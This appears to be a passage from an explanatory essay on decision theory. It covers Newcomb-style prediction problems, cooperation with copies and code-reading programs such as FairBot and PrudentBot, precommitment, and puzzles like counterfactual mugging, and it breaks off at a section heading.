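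The outcome is still determined. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find an answer, the machine will choose 1, and even the predictor can work that out. But writing 1 would make 1 the wrong answer. An external observer can forecast the choice correctly, because its forecast isn't an event in the universe and so can't affect the machine. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws already fix both *P* and *A*, so requiring them to match adds a third equation for only two unknowns.

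They think an embedded predictor will usually fail when the act depends on the forecast, but they accept that prediction works well when the predictor's influence is negligible, as when an astronomer calculates the orbit of Jupiter. The first claim seems too strong for a choice between two options. An agent can respond to a forecast in four ways: always choose 0, always choose 1, do what was forecast, or do the opposite. Only the last makes a correct forecast impossible.

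*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox shows anything about whether deterministic systems are predictable. The disagreement is partly about what "predictable" should mean, since both sides can accept that the machine's act follows from earlier conditions. The narrower result is enough for Newcomb's problem, namely that no predictor can announce a correct forecast to a player determined to defy it.

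The opaque box normally prevents this by hiding the forecast. But the philosopher Michael Scriven had already described a version in which the contrary agent works out the forecast herself. A player who could do that might take both boxes whenever the Predictor expected one, and one whenever it expected both. The Predictor can therefore be infallible only about players who can't reproduce its calculation or don't use it to contradict the forecast. If the player and the Predictor each try to simulate the other in full, neither will finish.

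Yudkowsky's graph depends on a similar assumption, that the player doesn't see the prediction before she chooses. An arrow runs from the player's computation to the prediction, and a computation includes its inputs. If she sees the prediction first, it becomes one of those inputs, and the arrows form a loop, which an ordinary causal graph can't contain. In problems where she can see the prediction, she therefore has to choose a whole policy instead of a single act.

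## How the theory treats copies and similar agents

When the Predictor simulates Andy, the simulated Andy wins nothing. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the second run of the computation belongs to another player with stakes of its own. Each player secretly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about their own points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
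|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores higher in both columns, so it dominates. But two players who defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

Suppose Dora is an uploaded mind, like Andy, and plays against an exact copy of herself that receives the same inputs. If she follows CDT, she holds the copy's move fixed while she varies her own, so she defects. If she follows TDT, she draws one node for the output of her computation, with arrows to both moves. The output "cooperate" gives her 3 points and "defect" gives her 1, so she cooperates. She never considers the 5 or the 0, because either payoff would require one computation to return two different outputs. Planning to cooperate and then switching at the last moment doesn't help, since the copy switches too.

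Dora cooperates even if she doesn't care about the copy's score. An evidential agent also cooperates, because her move is strong evidence of what the copy will do.

### Lewis's equivalence

David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. His version, in which each player can take or leave a thousand dollars, has these payoffs:

| | Other player leaves the $1,000 | Other player takes the $1,000 |
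|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Every entry is the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the million depends on another person's choice instead of a forecast. Lewis thought this made no difference. A Newcomb problem needs a process that the player can't influence and that tends to match what she does. A replica facing the same choice is such a process, whether it chooses before her, after her or at the same time.

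Lewis was a two-boxer, so he concluded that a rational player defects even against a replica. A one-boxer can accept his equivalence between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem and conclude that she should cooperate. But the equivalence covers only opponents whose moves tend to match the player's. A stranger's move may have nothing to do with hers, so a game can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma without being a Newcomb problem.

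### How likely a match has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the other player's move matches Dora's, and suppose that it is the same whichever move she makes. Her expected scores are

- cooperate: 3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- defect: 1 × *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating is better if 7*p* > 5, so *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71%. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is

*p* > (*T* − *S*) / [(*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)]

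where *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. Lewis's dollar amounts give 50.05%, the accuracy that Newcomb's Predictor needs. The threshold is higher in the points version because defecting offers more compared with what mutual cooperation gains.

Dora may instead have a probability *q* that her opponent is an exact copy. If everyone else flips a coin, her opponent matches her with probability *q* + ½(1 − *q*). This exceeds 5/7 when *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%. More generally, if other players cooperate with probability *c*, whatever she does, she should cooperate when *q* is above (1 + *c*) / (3 + *c*):

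| How players who aren't copies behave | Chance of a copy needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| They always defect | 1/3 |
| They flip a coin | 3/7 |
| They always cooperate | 1/2 |

The more likely strangers are to cooperate, the more confident Dora must be that she faces a copy for cooperating to be worthwhile. Cooperating with a copy gains her 2 points. With a stranger, whose choice doesn't depend on hers, she loses 1 point by cooperating if the stranger defects and 2 if the stranger cooperates.

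In TDT, *p* has to measure how much the opponent's move depends on the output of the agent's computation. Suppose that in half of all pairs, both players have a trait from their upbringing that they can't detect, and in the other half neither does. The trait makes a player 95% likely to cooperate, while players without it are 95% likely to defect. The two players' moves match 90.5% of the time, so a simple evidential agent cooperates. A TDT agent treats the trait like the gene in the chewing-gum problem. She gives her opponent a 50% chance of cooperating whether her computation outputs cooperation or defection, so she defects.

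### People who reason alike

The argument for cooperating with someone similar is older than TDT. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote a later statement of it by J. V. Howard. The argument is that two completely rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer, so each should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this *superrationality* and thought it was enough for the players to know they had similar mental abilities. Barasz and colleagues call that last claim highly controversial.

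Yudkowsky says that TDT formalises superrationality and permits mutual cooperation "under certain circumstances". For exact copies with the same inputs, this is clear from the graph. People are never in that position, because they have different memories and even face slightly different questions.

Yudkowsky discusses similar agents using the chewing-gum problem. Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman asks whether Norman should. If we replace both names with "I", they are asking the same question. Someone who had inspected both minds but didn't know either decision could, on learning one decision, infer the other. Yudkowsky therefore gives Mary and Norman a common computation node.

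He uses such nodes to explain how the correlation between gum and the gene could survive after people had read the studies. In a population of causal theorists, everybody would start chewing, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. So he imagines that the gene determines how people decide. People without it follow simple EDT and avoid gum, while carriers follow some other method and chew. His graph has one node for each method, and the gene determines which one governs a person's choice.

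Louie, a carrier, might think, "If only I avoided gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene." On Yudkowsky's graph, this thought assumes that Louie's method returns "avoid" for him and "chew" for every other carrier. If it returned "avoid" for all of them, nobody would chew, and avoiding gum would not be evidence about who has the gene. Louie's similarity to other people therefore gives him a reason to chew the gum, just as Dora's similarity to her copy gives her a reason to cooperate.

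This treatment sits uneasily with Yudkowsky's own rule that two runs share a node only if they have the same inputs, because Mary's and Norman's inputs differ. He has to say that the differences don't matter at the right level of abstraction. That is plausible when both are calculating the same death rates, but it is less plausible when two strangers are wondering whether to trust each other. (What makes two physical processes the same computation is a harder question, and it arises even for machines.)

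The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in the 1980s to players who assume that their opponents think as they do. Barasz and colleagues quote his warning that such a player risks resembling the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that his play would have won if only everyone else had played correctly. This is a good objection to taking similarity for granted, but it doesn't refute TDT, which tells Dora to defect when *q* is too low.

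TDT seems to give people little reason to cooperate with strangers. Two people can both cooperate for unrelated reasons, one because of Howard's argument and the other out of kindness. If the first had reached the opposite conclusion, the second would still have cooperated. Suppose that 80% of the people who don't reason like Dora cooperate. For cooperation to be worthwhile, she then needs at least a 47% chance of facing someone who reasons like her. A high rate of cooperation in the group doesn't show that she has that chance, because she would also need to know why people cooperate.

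### Programs that read each other's code

Players who are computer programs can check how their opponents reason. Binmore suggested that a game between programs could begin with an exchange of their Gödel numbers, which are numerical encodings of their code. Moshe Tennenholtz later studied this kind of game and defined a *program equilibrium*. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains, this is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing which program to submit, meaning that neither side can do better by switching programs while the other keeps theirs.

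The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. (A standard technique, quining, lets a program refer to its own code.) Two CliqueBots get 3 points each. The pair is an equilibrium because if one side submits a different program, the other side's CliqueBot defects, and the new program gets at most 1 point.

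A causal agent can accept this argument, because her choice of program physically affects what the opponent reads and therefore what the opponent does. Program equilibrium shows that open code makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't show that CDT is wrong about closed-door games like Dora's.

CliqueBot's cooperation is also fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy's code, the two programs no longer match, and both defect. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

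A program can also simulate its opponent and copy the resulting move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, but adding a little randomness prevents this. One of the programs in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the move. If ε is 1%, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy that move.

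### How two FairBots come to cooperate

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, instead of simulating the opponent. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Its proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

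It isn't obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □A for "A has a proof". The two programs' code guarantees that

□A → B

□B → A

Now suppose that "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and B has a proof, so by the two lines above, both programs cooperate. This gives

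□(A and B) → (A and B)

Löb's theorem applies to statements of this form. By the theorem, if the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S. Here S is "A and B", so there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the part it is looking for, so both cooperate.

The theorem can look like a licence to assume whatever one wants. Its proof relies on a sentence L that refers to itself:

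L: "if L has a proof, then S"

1. Suppose that L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "L has a proof". Combining this with L gives a proof of S.
2. We are assuming that the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". So if L has a proof, S is true.
3. Step 2 is just what L states, so the system has now proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 2, S is true. The system can carry out all of these steps itself, so it proves S.

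Two FairBots cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and defects only if it finds none. Two programs that instead search for a proof that the opponent will defect, and defect if they find one, must defect against each other by the same argument.

The proof doesn't require the two programs to have identical code. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues add that a FairBot that checks proofs only up to some length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. The two programs don't need a common computation node, because each can work out from the other's code what the other will do.

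### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 3 points, when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect in FairBot and illustrate it with a joke about the common cold. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. She is formally in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent that always cooperates, but nobody thinks she should go out and spread the virus in return.

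Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests.

PrudentBot's second test needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires this axiom, because an inconsistent system can prove anything and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

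With Dora's payoffs, the three programs score as follows:

| Program | Exact copy | Copy with reworded code | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that a proof-based program of this kind that doesn't check this can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If the program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot by checking only whether its opponent will cooperate with it.

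In these matches, PrudentBot acts as a TDT agent would. It cooperates when the opponent's move depends on its own and defects when the opponent would cooperate anyway. But it follows a rule written for one game. It doesn't compare the expected utility of its possible outputs, so its success isn't direct evidence for TDT. A program from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* comes closer to TDT's question by searching for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. Two of these programs also cooperate. (An "if" statement can be provable for trivial reasons, however, and this can mislead programs that rely on one.)

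No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot does badly against TrollBot because it defects against DefectBot. They think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they haven't found a precise definition of the best program that disregards such opponents.

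They are cautious about applying their results. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. Their programs may need impractically long computations. The programs also exchange code with perfect reliability, while people can sometimes read each other well but not perfectly.

### Working out which copy one is

An agent who has copies may not know which of them she is. In Dora's game this makes no difference, because both players face the same payoffs. In other games it matters, and sharing an output can even hurt the copies. Suppose two copies sit in identical rooms and win a prize only if they open different doors. Whichever door their computation selects, they both open it and lose. Their best option is to toss separate coins, which gives them an even chance of winning. If the rooms have visible numbers, they can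 do better by each opening the door with their own room's number, but then they have different inputs and are following a policy.

A harder case involves probabilities. A machine tosses a fair coin. After heads, it runs Dora's program in one room, and after tails, in nine identical rooms. Each run can press a button. If they press, a charity gains $10 in total after tails and loses $30 after heads. Dora cares only about the charity, and she knows that every run will do the same thing. Averaged over many tosses, pressing changes the charity's funds by

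½ × $10 − ½ × $30 = −$10

so she shouldn't press. But once she is running, she may reason that nine of the ten rooms she could be in belong to tails. If she therefore puts the chance of tails at 90%, pressing seems to be worth

0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $30 = $6

This counts the nine runs twice. They make tails nine times as likely from her point of view, and she also credits her output with their combined effect. She can avoid the mistake by using a 50% probability of tails and counting the effects of all the runs, or by using 90% and counting only her own run's share, a ninth of the $10. Under either method, she should not press.

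If the charity instead received $10 from *each* run after tails, she should press under both methods. TDT's formula requires her to consider every run that depends on her output, but it doesn't specify the probability she should assign to being any particular run. She needs a separate rule for that, and it has to fit how she adds up the consequences.

Yudkowsky's list of puzzles like Newcomb's includes a related problem from a 2004 piece by Weiner. Your friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some people are robots without knowing it, and robots have rockets in their heels that fire only during a rescue. In similar accidents, every robot has decided to jump in and nearly every human has decided not to. A simple evidential agent would jump, because jumping is good evidence that she has rockets. If a TDT agent treats being a robot like carrying the gene in the gum problem, she jumps only if her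 chance of having rockets already justifies the risk.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent in the real world has to learn whether other agents resemble it. AIXI can't do this properly, because it can't model an exact copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI's hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about *universes*. Each hypothesis predicts both the agent's own actions and its observations. The agent revises its beliefs about the universe after each action and observation.

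They distinguish their approach from two earlier variants of AIXI. Self-AIXI, from 2023, predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter proposed in 2025, has a single model of both, but its hypotheses still don't include its own behaviour.

Meulemans and colleagues measure how closely an agent's beliefs link its own policy π to its environment ν, which may include other agents. If *w* is the agent's prior probability, the degree of similarity in a universe made up of π and ν is

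S = log [*w*(π, ν) / (*w*(π) · *w*(ν))]

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and is sure that the other player is the same type. The probability that both are cooperators is ½, whereas it would be ¼ if the two were independent. The ratio is 2, so S is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If S is 0 in every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one that leaves itself out of its model.

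Meulemans and colleagues' main result for repeated games requires that the agent give every possible action some probability, and that its prior give some weight to the universe the agent inhabits, including the agent's own behaviour there. The second condition is hard to meet because changing the prior can change the behaviour it has to cover. They prove that a suitable predictor exists, at least as a mathematical ideal.

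They prove that play approaches what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium* under these conditions, provided the agents can see every past move. For any margin of error ε, there is a finite time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs and those beliefs predict the rest of the game to within ε. A second theorem shows that if all the agents start with the same beliefs, their play also approaches an equilibrium in which they agree about what would follow from each possible action.

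Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. If each agent believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it does, both cooperate, and neither sees anything to contradict its belief. But mutual defection can be an equilibrium too, so the theorems don't guarantee that similar agents will cooperate.

In one of the paper's examples, whether two identical agents end up cooperating depends on their prior. They play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are identical. Each begins with a probability α that its opponent is a copy, and otherwise treats the opponent as a random draw from a large set of policies. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of Dora's 5, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating gains 1 point against a copy and loses 1 point against anyone else. An agent therefore cooperates once it thinks its opponent is more likely than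 not to be a copy.

At first they both defect. Each round in which their moves match is evidence that they are copies, because two unrelated policies would probably have diverged. Let *m* be the prior probability that a random policy would have defected in every round so far. The agents begin to cooperate when

α > *m* / (1 + *m*)

To see how this works, suppose that 5% of the random policies defect forever, and that half of the others still defecting stop in each round. If α is 10%, the agents' beliefs change like this:

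| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that a random policy would still be defecting | Chance that the opponent is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 28% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 40% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% |

They defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth. If α were 4%, they would defect forever and could never rule out that the opponent was an unrelated policy that always defects.

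Meulemans and colleagues favour a large α because their prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument shows that a copy deserves far more weight than any one opponent running a different program. It doesn't show that a copy deserves more weight than all such opponents together, because there are vastly many other programs an opponent could run, and their combined weight may still be large.

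These agents also don't follow TDT. Meulemans and colleagues set FDT aside partly because it is hard to formalise for long sequences of decisions. Their agents instead choose by conditioning on their next action, as the action-evidential agents of Everitt and colleagues do, and so have the same problem as EDT. S measures any link between an agent's policy and its environment, so a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats can count in the same way as shared code. Like the agent that wouldn't pet the kitten, such an agent may avoid a harmless action because taking it would be evidence of something bad.

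## Precommitment, self-modification and the choice of policies

An agent who avoids a harmless action because it would be bad news might do better with another way of deciding, and she may be able to see this in advance. Yudkowsky uses this possibility to test decision theories. He asks whether an agent who follows a theory would rather follow a different one when she looks ahead to the problems she will face. He argues that CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, and that EDT fails it in a problem much like the one about chewing gum.

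### Binding oneself in advance

Suppose a causal agent learns at 6 a.m. that the Predictor will examine her at 7 and that she will face the boxes at 8. Someone offers her a pill that makes resolutions unbreakable. If she takes it and resolves to take one box, the Predictor will notice and fill the box. Her resolution causes the prediction, so CDT recommends taking the pill and making the resolution. Against a perfect Predictor, she would pay up to $999,000 for the pill. Without it, she will take both boxes at 8 and get $1,000.

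She has no similar reason to bind herself to avoid gum, since resolving to avoid it can't change her genes. Yudkowsky offers this as a first answer to Nozick's challenge to find a difference between the two problems. A causal theorist can accept the difference because her own theory implies it.

This doesn't yet show that CDT is at fault. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted. The causal agent, by contrast, prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at both 6 and 8 a.m. She binds herself early to influence the Predictor, which she can no longer do by 8. Yudkowsky considers this defense and replies that a player who decides on one box at 8 a.m. gets the same million as one who decided at 6. If the time of the decision makes no difference to the outcome, he argues, a good theory shouldn't make an agent pay to decide early. A causal theorist will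 insist that only the early decision causes the player to get the million, and Yudkowsky admits that this is the same disagreement they started with.

He tests EDT with a problem he calls Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other a desire for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will later receive $1 million. Each subject then chooses an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra $1,000. Of the people who chose each flavour in the past, 90% had drunk the matching soda. An evidential agent values her options like this:

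| | Eat chocolate | Eat vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before she drinks the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Deciding after she drinks it | $900,000 | $101,000 |

In Newcomb's soda problem, an evidential decision theorist would like to commit to eating vanilla ice cream before she drinks, because her decision at that point isn't evidence about which soda she will get. After drinking, she eats chocolate instead, giving up $1,000 for evidence that she got the soda she hoped for.

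Yudkowsky put the soda problem and Newcomb's problem to four friends who hadn't heard of either. Three took one box and one took both, but all four chose vanilla. He concedes that the sample is small, but the answers count against Nozick's suggestion that people weigh evidential and causal considerations together and one-box because the evidential stake is so much larger. The evidential stake is about as large in the soda problem, so people who reasoned that way would choose chocolate.

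### Which problems make a fair test

Yudkowsky calls an agent's way of deciding *reflectively inconsistent* if it leads her to wish she had a different one. He doesn't always treat this as a fault. Suppose a superintelligence will kill a woman's daughter unless she chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, and it reads her thoughts to make sure she does. She should rewrite her own mind to choose that way if she can, however good her old way of choosing was.

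He therefore limits the test to *decision-determined* problems. The rules of such a problem may refer to which choice an agent makes, but not to her genes, her name or how she reasons. Newcomb's problem qualifies because its rules refer only to the player's choice, once when the Predictor acts on it at 7 a.m. and again when she picks up the boxes at 8. A player who takes one box because of her horoscope still gets the million. Yudkowsky calls these problems fair because an agent who does badly in one could have had the better payoff by deciding differently, for whatever reason, so she can't blame her result on a prejudice against her theory.

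*Action-determined* problems are a narrower class, in which the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can outperform a causal agent on these problems. Newcomb's problem isn't one of them, because the Predictor responds to a choice the player has yet to make.

A record of past payoffs can't establish that a problem is decision-determined. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and everyone else ill for a day. If only people with that genotype had ever chosen B, it would look as though the choice alone determined the length of the illness. Yudkowsky therefore applies his definition to the mechanism that produces the payoffs. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem isn't decision-determined by that standard. In a footnote, Nozick has the Predictor leave the box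 empty if it foresees that the player will toss a coin, so the payoff depends on how she decides as well as on what she decides.

Yudkowsky then describes an imaginary agent, Gloria. In any decision-determined problem whose rules she knows, she works out the expected payoff for agents who make each choice, and picks the choice with the highest expected payoff. By construction, no other agent does better on average. Reena, a causal agent who can make unbreakable resolutions, doesn't know which problems she will meet, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do. In Yudkowsky's view, Reena turns herself into Gloria by doing this.

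Gloria is only a benchmark, because she has no method for problems that she doesn't fully understand or that aren't purely decision-determined. Yudkowsky intends TDT to match her choices on the problems she can handle and to cover other cases too. On this basis, he claims that evidential and causal agents who could rewrite themselves would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems.

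*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* questions whether success on fair problems should carry so much weight. The universe is often unfair, and an imperfect predictor will probably understand some ways of reasoning better than others. Some agents might even want to get rid of anyone they can't predict. Two people who make the same choice could then fare differently because of how they reached it. This is a good reason to doubt that the winner on fair problems is the best theory to have. But it doesn't help a causal theorist explain her losses in Newcomb's problem, where her reasoning affects the outcome only through her choice.

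### The driver in the desert

Yudkowsky uses a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that such problems also arise outside games with alien predictors. A man's car has broken down in the desert. The only passing driver will take him home if she expects him to reward her when they get there. In Yudkowsky's figures, the trip costs her $20 and the reward is $100. The man can't lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home, paying will only make him poorer, so he won't pay. The driver sees this and leaves him behind.

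She wants to make a profit and has no grudge against his way of reasoning. She also doesn't need to judge character perfectly. Suppose the man values his life at $1 million. Being someone who will pay is then worth $100 if it raises his chance of rescue by just 0.01 percentage points. Yudkowsky accepts that real cases are less tidy than his definition, because some people blush more easily than others and some wrongly believe they will keep their word.

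A causal agent might still pay to protect his reputation, just as he might take one box today if that leads the Predictor to fill tomorrow's. But this works only if others judge him by his past acts. If the driver judges him by his face, or if he will never need another lift, CDT gives him no reason to pay. Even in a series of games, reputation may give him no reason to take one box. If everyone knows there will be five rounds, a causal agent will take both boxes in the fifth. The Predictor can foresee this whatever the agent does in the fourth, so the agent has no reason to take one box then either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round.

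### Does success measure rationality?

Gibbard and Harper gave the standard reply for CDT, which is that the Predictor rewards irrationality. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, James Joyce has a two-boxer called Rachel defend her choice to Irene, who took one box and is rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the kind of person who leaves the $1,000. But she argues that, given the kind of person she is, $1,000 was the most she could get, so she was right to take it. She envies Irene's options but doesn't think Irene chose well.

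Yudkowsky replies that Rachel wishes only to be someone who takes one box, not to have any particular genes or way of thinking, and that she could be that person by taking one box. Rachel, though, treats the kind of person she is as a fact settled before the game, like having a gene.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the stand-off by comparing decision theory to experimental science. A medical trial varies one thing, the drug, holds other causes steady, and measures what happens to the patients. A thought experiment about Newcomb's problem can vary either of two things:

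| What the experiment varies | When it starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The act | when the player faces the boxes | two-boxing gains $1,000 |
| The decision theory the player uses | when she adopts the theory | theories that recommend one-boxing gain $999,000 |

Both results are about causes and effects, so a person can favour one-boxing without accepting EDT. Greene thinks the two sides disagree about what the experiment should vary, not about how to define expected utility. The same method gives the usual answer to the gum problem, because neither an act nor a theory affects a person's genes.

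Greene also rejects the complaint that the Predictor rewards irrationality. The Predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Someone who thinks one-boxing is irrational should accept that rational people end up poorer in this game. But Greene excludes cases in which an agent gains or loses because of the theory she holds. If someone poisoned every patient who received a flu drug, we could not use the results to judge the drug. This exclusion is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a fair problem.

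Greene prefers to vary the decision theory. Illness, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from what they want, but it would be odd if rationality did too. Among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational should be the ones who tend to do best. This is appealing, but Rachel can still say that she has to choose an act, not a theory. Greene's analysis shows exactly where she and Irene disagree, but doesn't force her to change her view.

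It also gives TDT less support than one might expect. If the Predictor made its forecast before the player was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the player, not her rationality. A TDT agent still takes one box in that case, as long as the forecast depends on her computation.

### Predictions made before the change

The same limit applies to causal agents who rewrite themselves. Suppose one Predictor scans a causal agent on Monday and another scans her on Wednesday. Both predict exactly what she will do on Friday, accounting for any changes she makes to herself before then. On Tuesday, she can rewrite her decision procedure. Programming herself to take one box in the Wednesday Predictor's game will cause that Predictor to fill the box, so she does. The Monday Predictor has already filled its box or left it empty,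 so she programs herself to take both boxes in its game. On Friday she gets a million dollars from the Wednesday Predictor's game and a thousand from the Monday Predictor's, although both predictions were equally accurate.

So Reena's resolution makes her act like Gloria only when the prediction comes after it, because CDT gives her no reason to extend it to earlier predictions. Yudkowsky describes a similar case, in which a causal agent first thinks about the problem after the Predictor has left. The agent agrees that it would have been better to be someone who switches methods at the last minute, but believes it is too late to become one.

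Soares and Fallenstein show how an opponent could exploit this. A researcher threatens a wealthy program with a computer virus. If she deploys it, she and the program will each lose at least $150 million unless the program pays her $100 million within a day. She is cautious and will deploy it only if she is confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is deployed, a causal program pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so she deploys the virus. She would not deploy it if the program were certain to refuse.

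A causal program that expects this threat can rewrite itself to refuse, if it does so before the researcher copies its code. In a second version, which Soares and Fallenstein call *retro blackmail*, she already has a copy of the original code. The program can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to deploy the virus, and she will use the old code to predict whether it does. A causal program treats her prediction as independent of its own choice. If it is sure that the program she is studying won't make the change, it expects to face the virus whether or not it rewrites itself, and refusing to pay would then lose it an extra $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid this improvement to its code.

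A TDT agent would link the researcher's calculation to its own decision about whether to make the change, since both result from the same computation. It would therefore make the change. This is an advantage over CDT, and it means a programmer can't start with a causal agent and expect it to correct itself, because self-modification leads a causal agent away from CDT but not all the way to TDT.

### A coin toss that the agent has lost

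TDT has a similar weakness. Vladimir Nesov showed it with a problem he called *Counterfactual Mugging*. In the version on the forum LessWrong, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

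| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Agent who would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent who learned of the game before the toss would want to be someone who pays, and would bind herself to paying if she could. In Nesov's version she can't, because she first hears about the game after she has lost. He also assumes that she will never see Omega again, and that if the universe has many branches, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them and she doesn't care about the rest. These assumptions leave her only a choice between keeping $100 and losing it.

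Causal and evidential agents refuse. In TDT's graph, the output of the agent's computation when she hears "tails" has arrows to both what she does now and what Omega would have predicted after heads, so the graph includes the connection that makes paying worthwhile. But if she has updated on the result of the toss, she gives heads a probability of zero. The output "pay" is then worth −$100 and "refuse" $0, so she refuses.

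That conclusion assumes that TDT requires her to update on everything she has seen, which is the natural reading of the 2009 formula. Since Yudkowsky never published the full algorithm, LessWrong's reference article *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined. It reports that he recommended paying if the game recurs, to improve the chance of getting the $10,000 next time, and notes that a causal agent could agree. It also lists Yudkowsky's post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* among those on the subject.

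If a TDT agent does refuse, she fails the test that Yudkowsky set for CDT, because before the toss she would have preferred a different way of deciding. A defender might reply that the problem isn't strictly decision-determined, since Yudkowsky's definition allows the rules to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces, and after heads she never faces the decision whether to pay. But this reply would also excuse CDT in the case that Yudkowsky considers the most realistic, because a man left in the desert never faces the decision whether to reward the driver.

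It is less clear that the agent *should* pay. Nesov himself asks whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in an imaginary case can count as winning. Refusal looks worse in a modified game, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. In Nesov's game, an agent who is asked for $100 and pays it never collects a reward, so a critic can accept paying in the modified game and still refuse in the original.

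### Choosing a policy before looking

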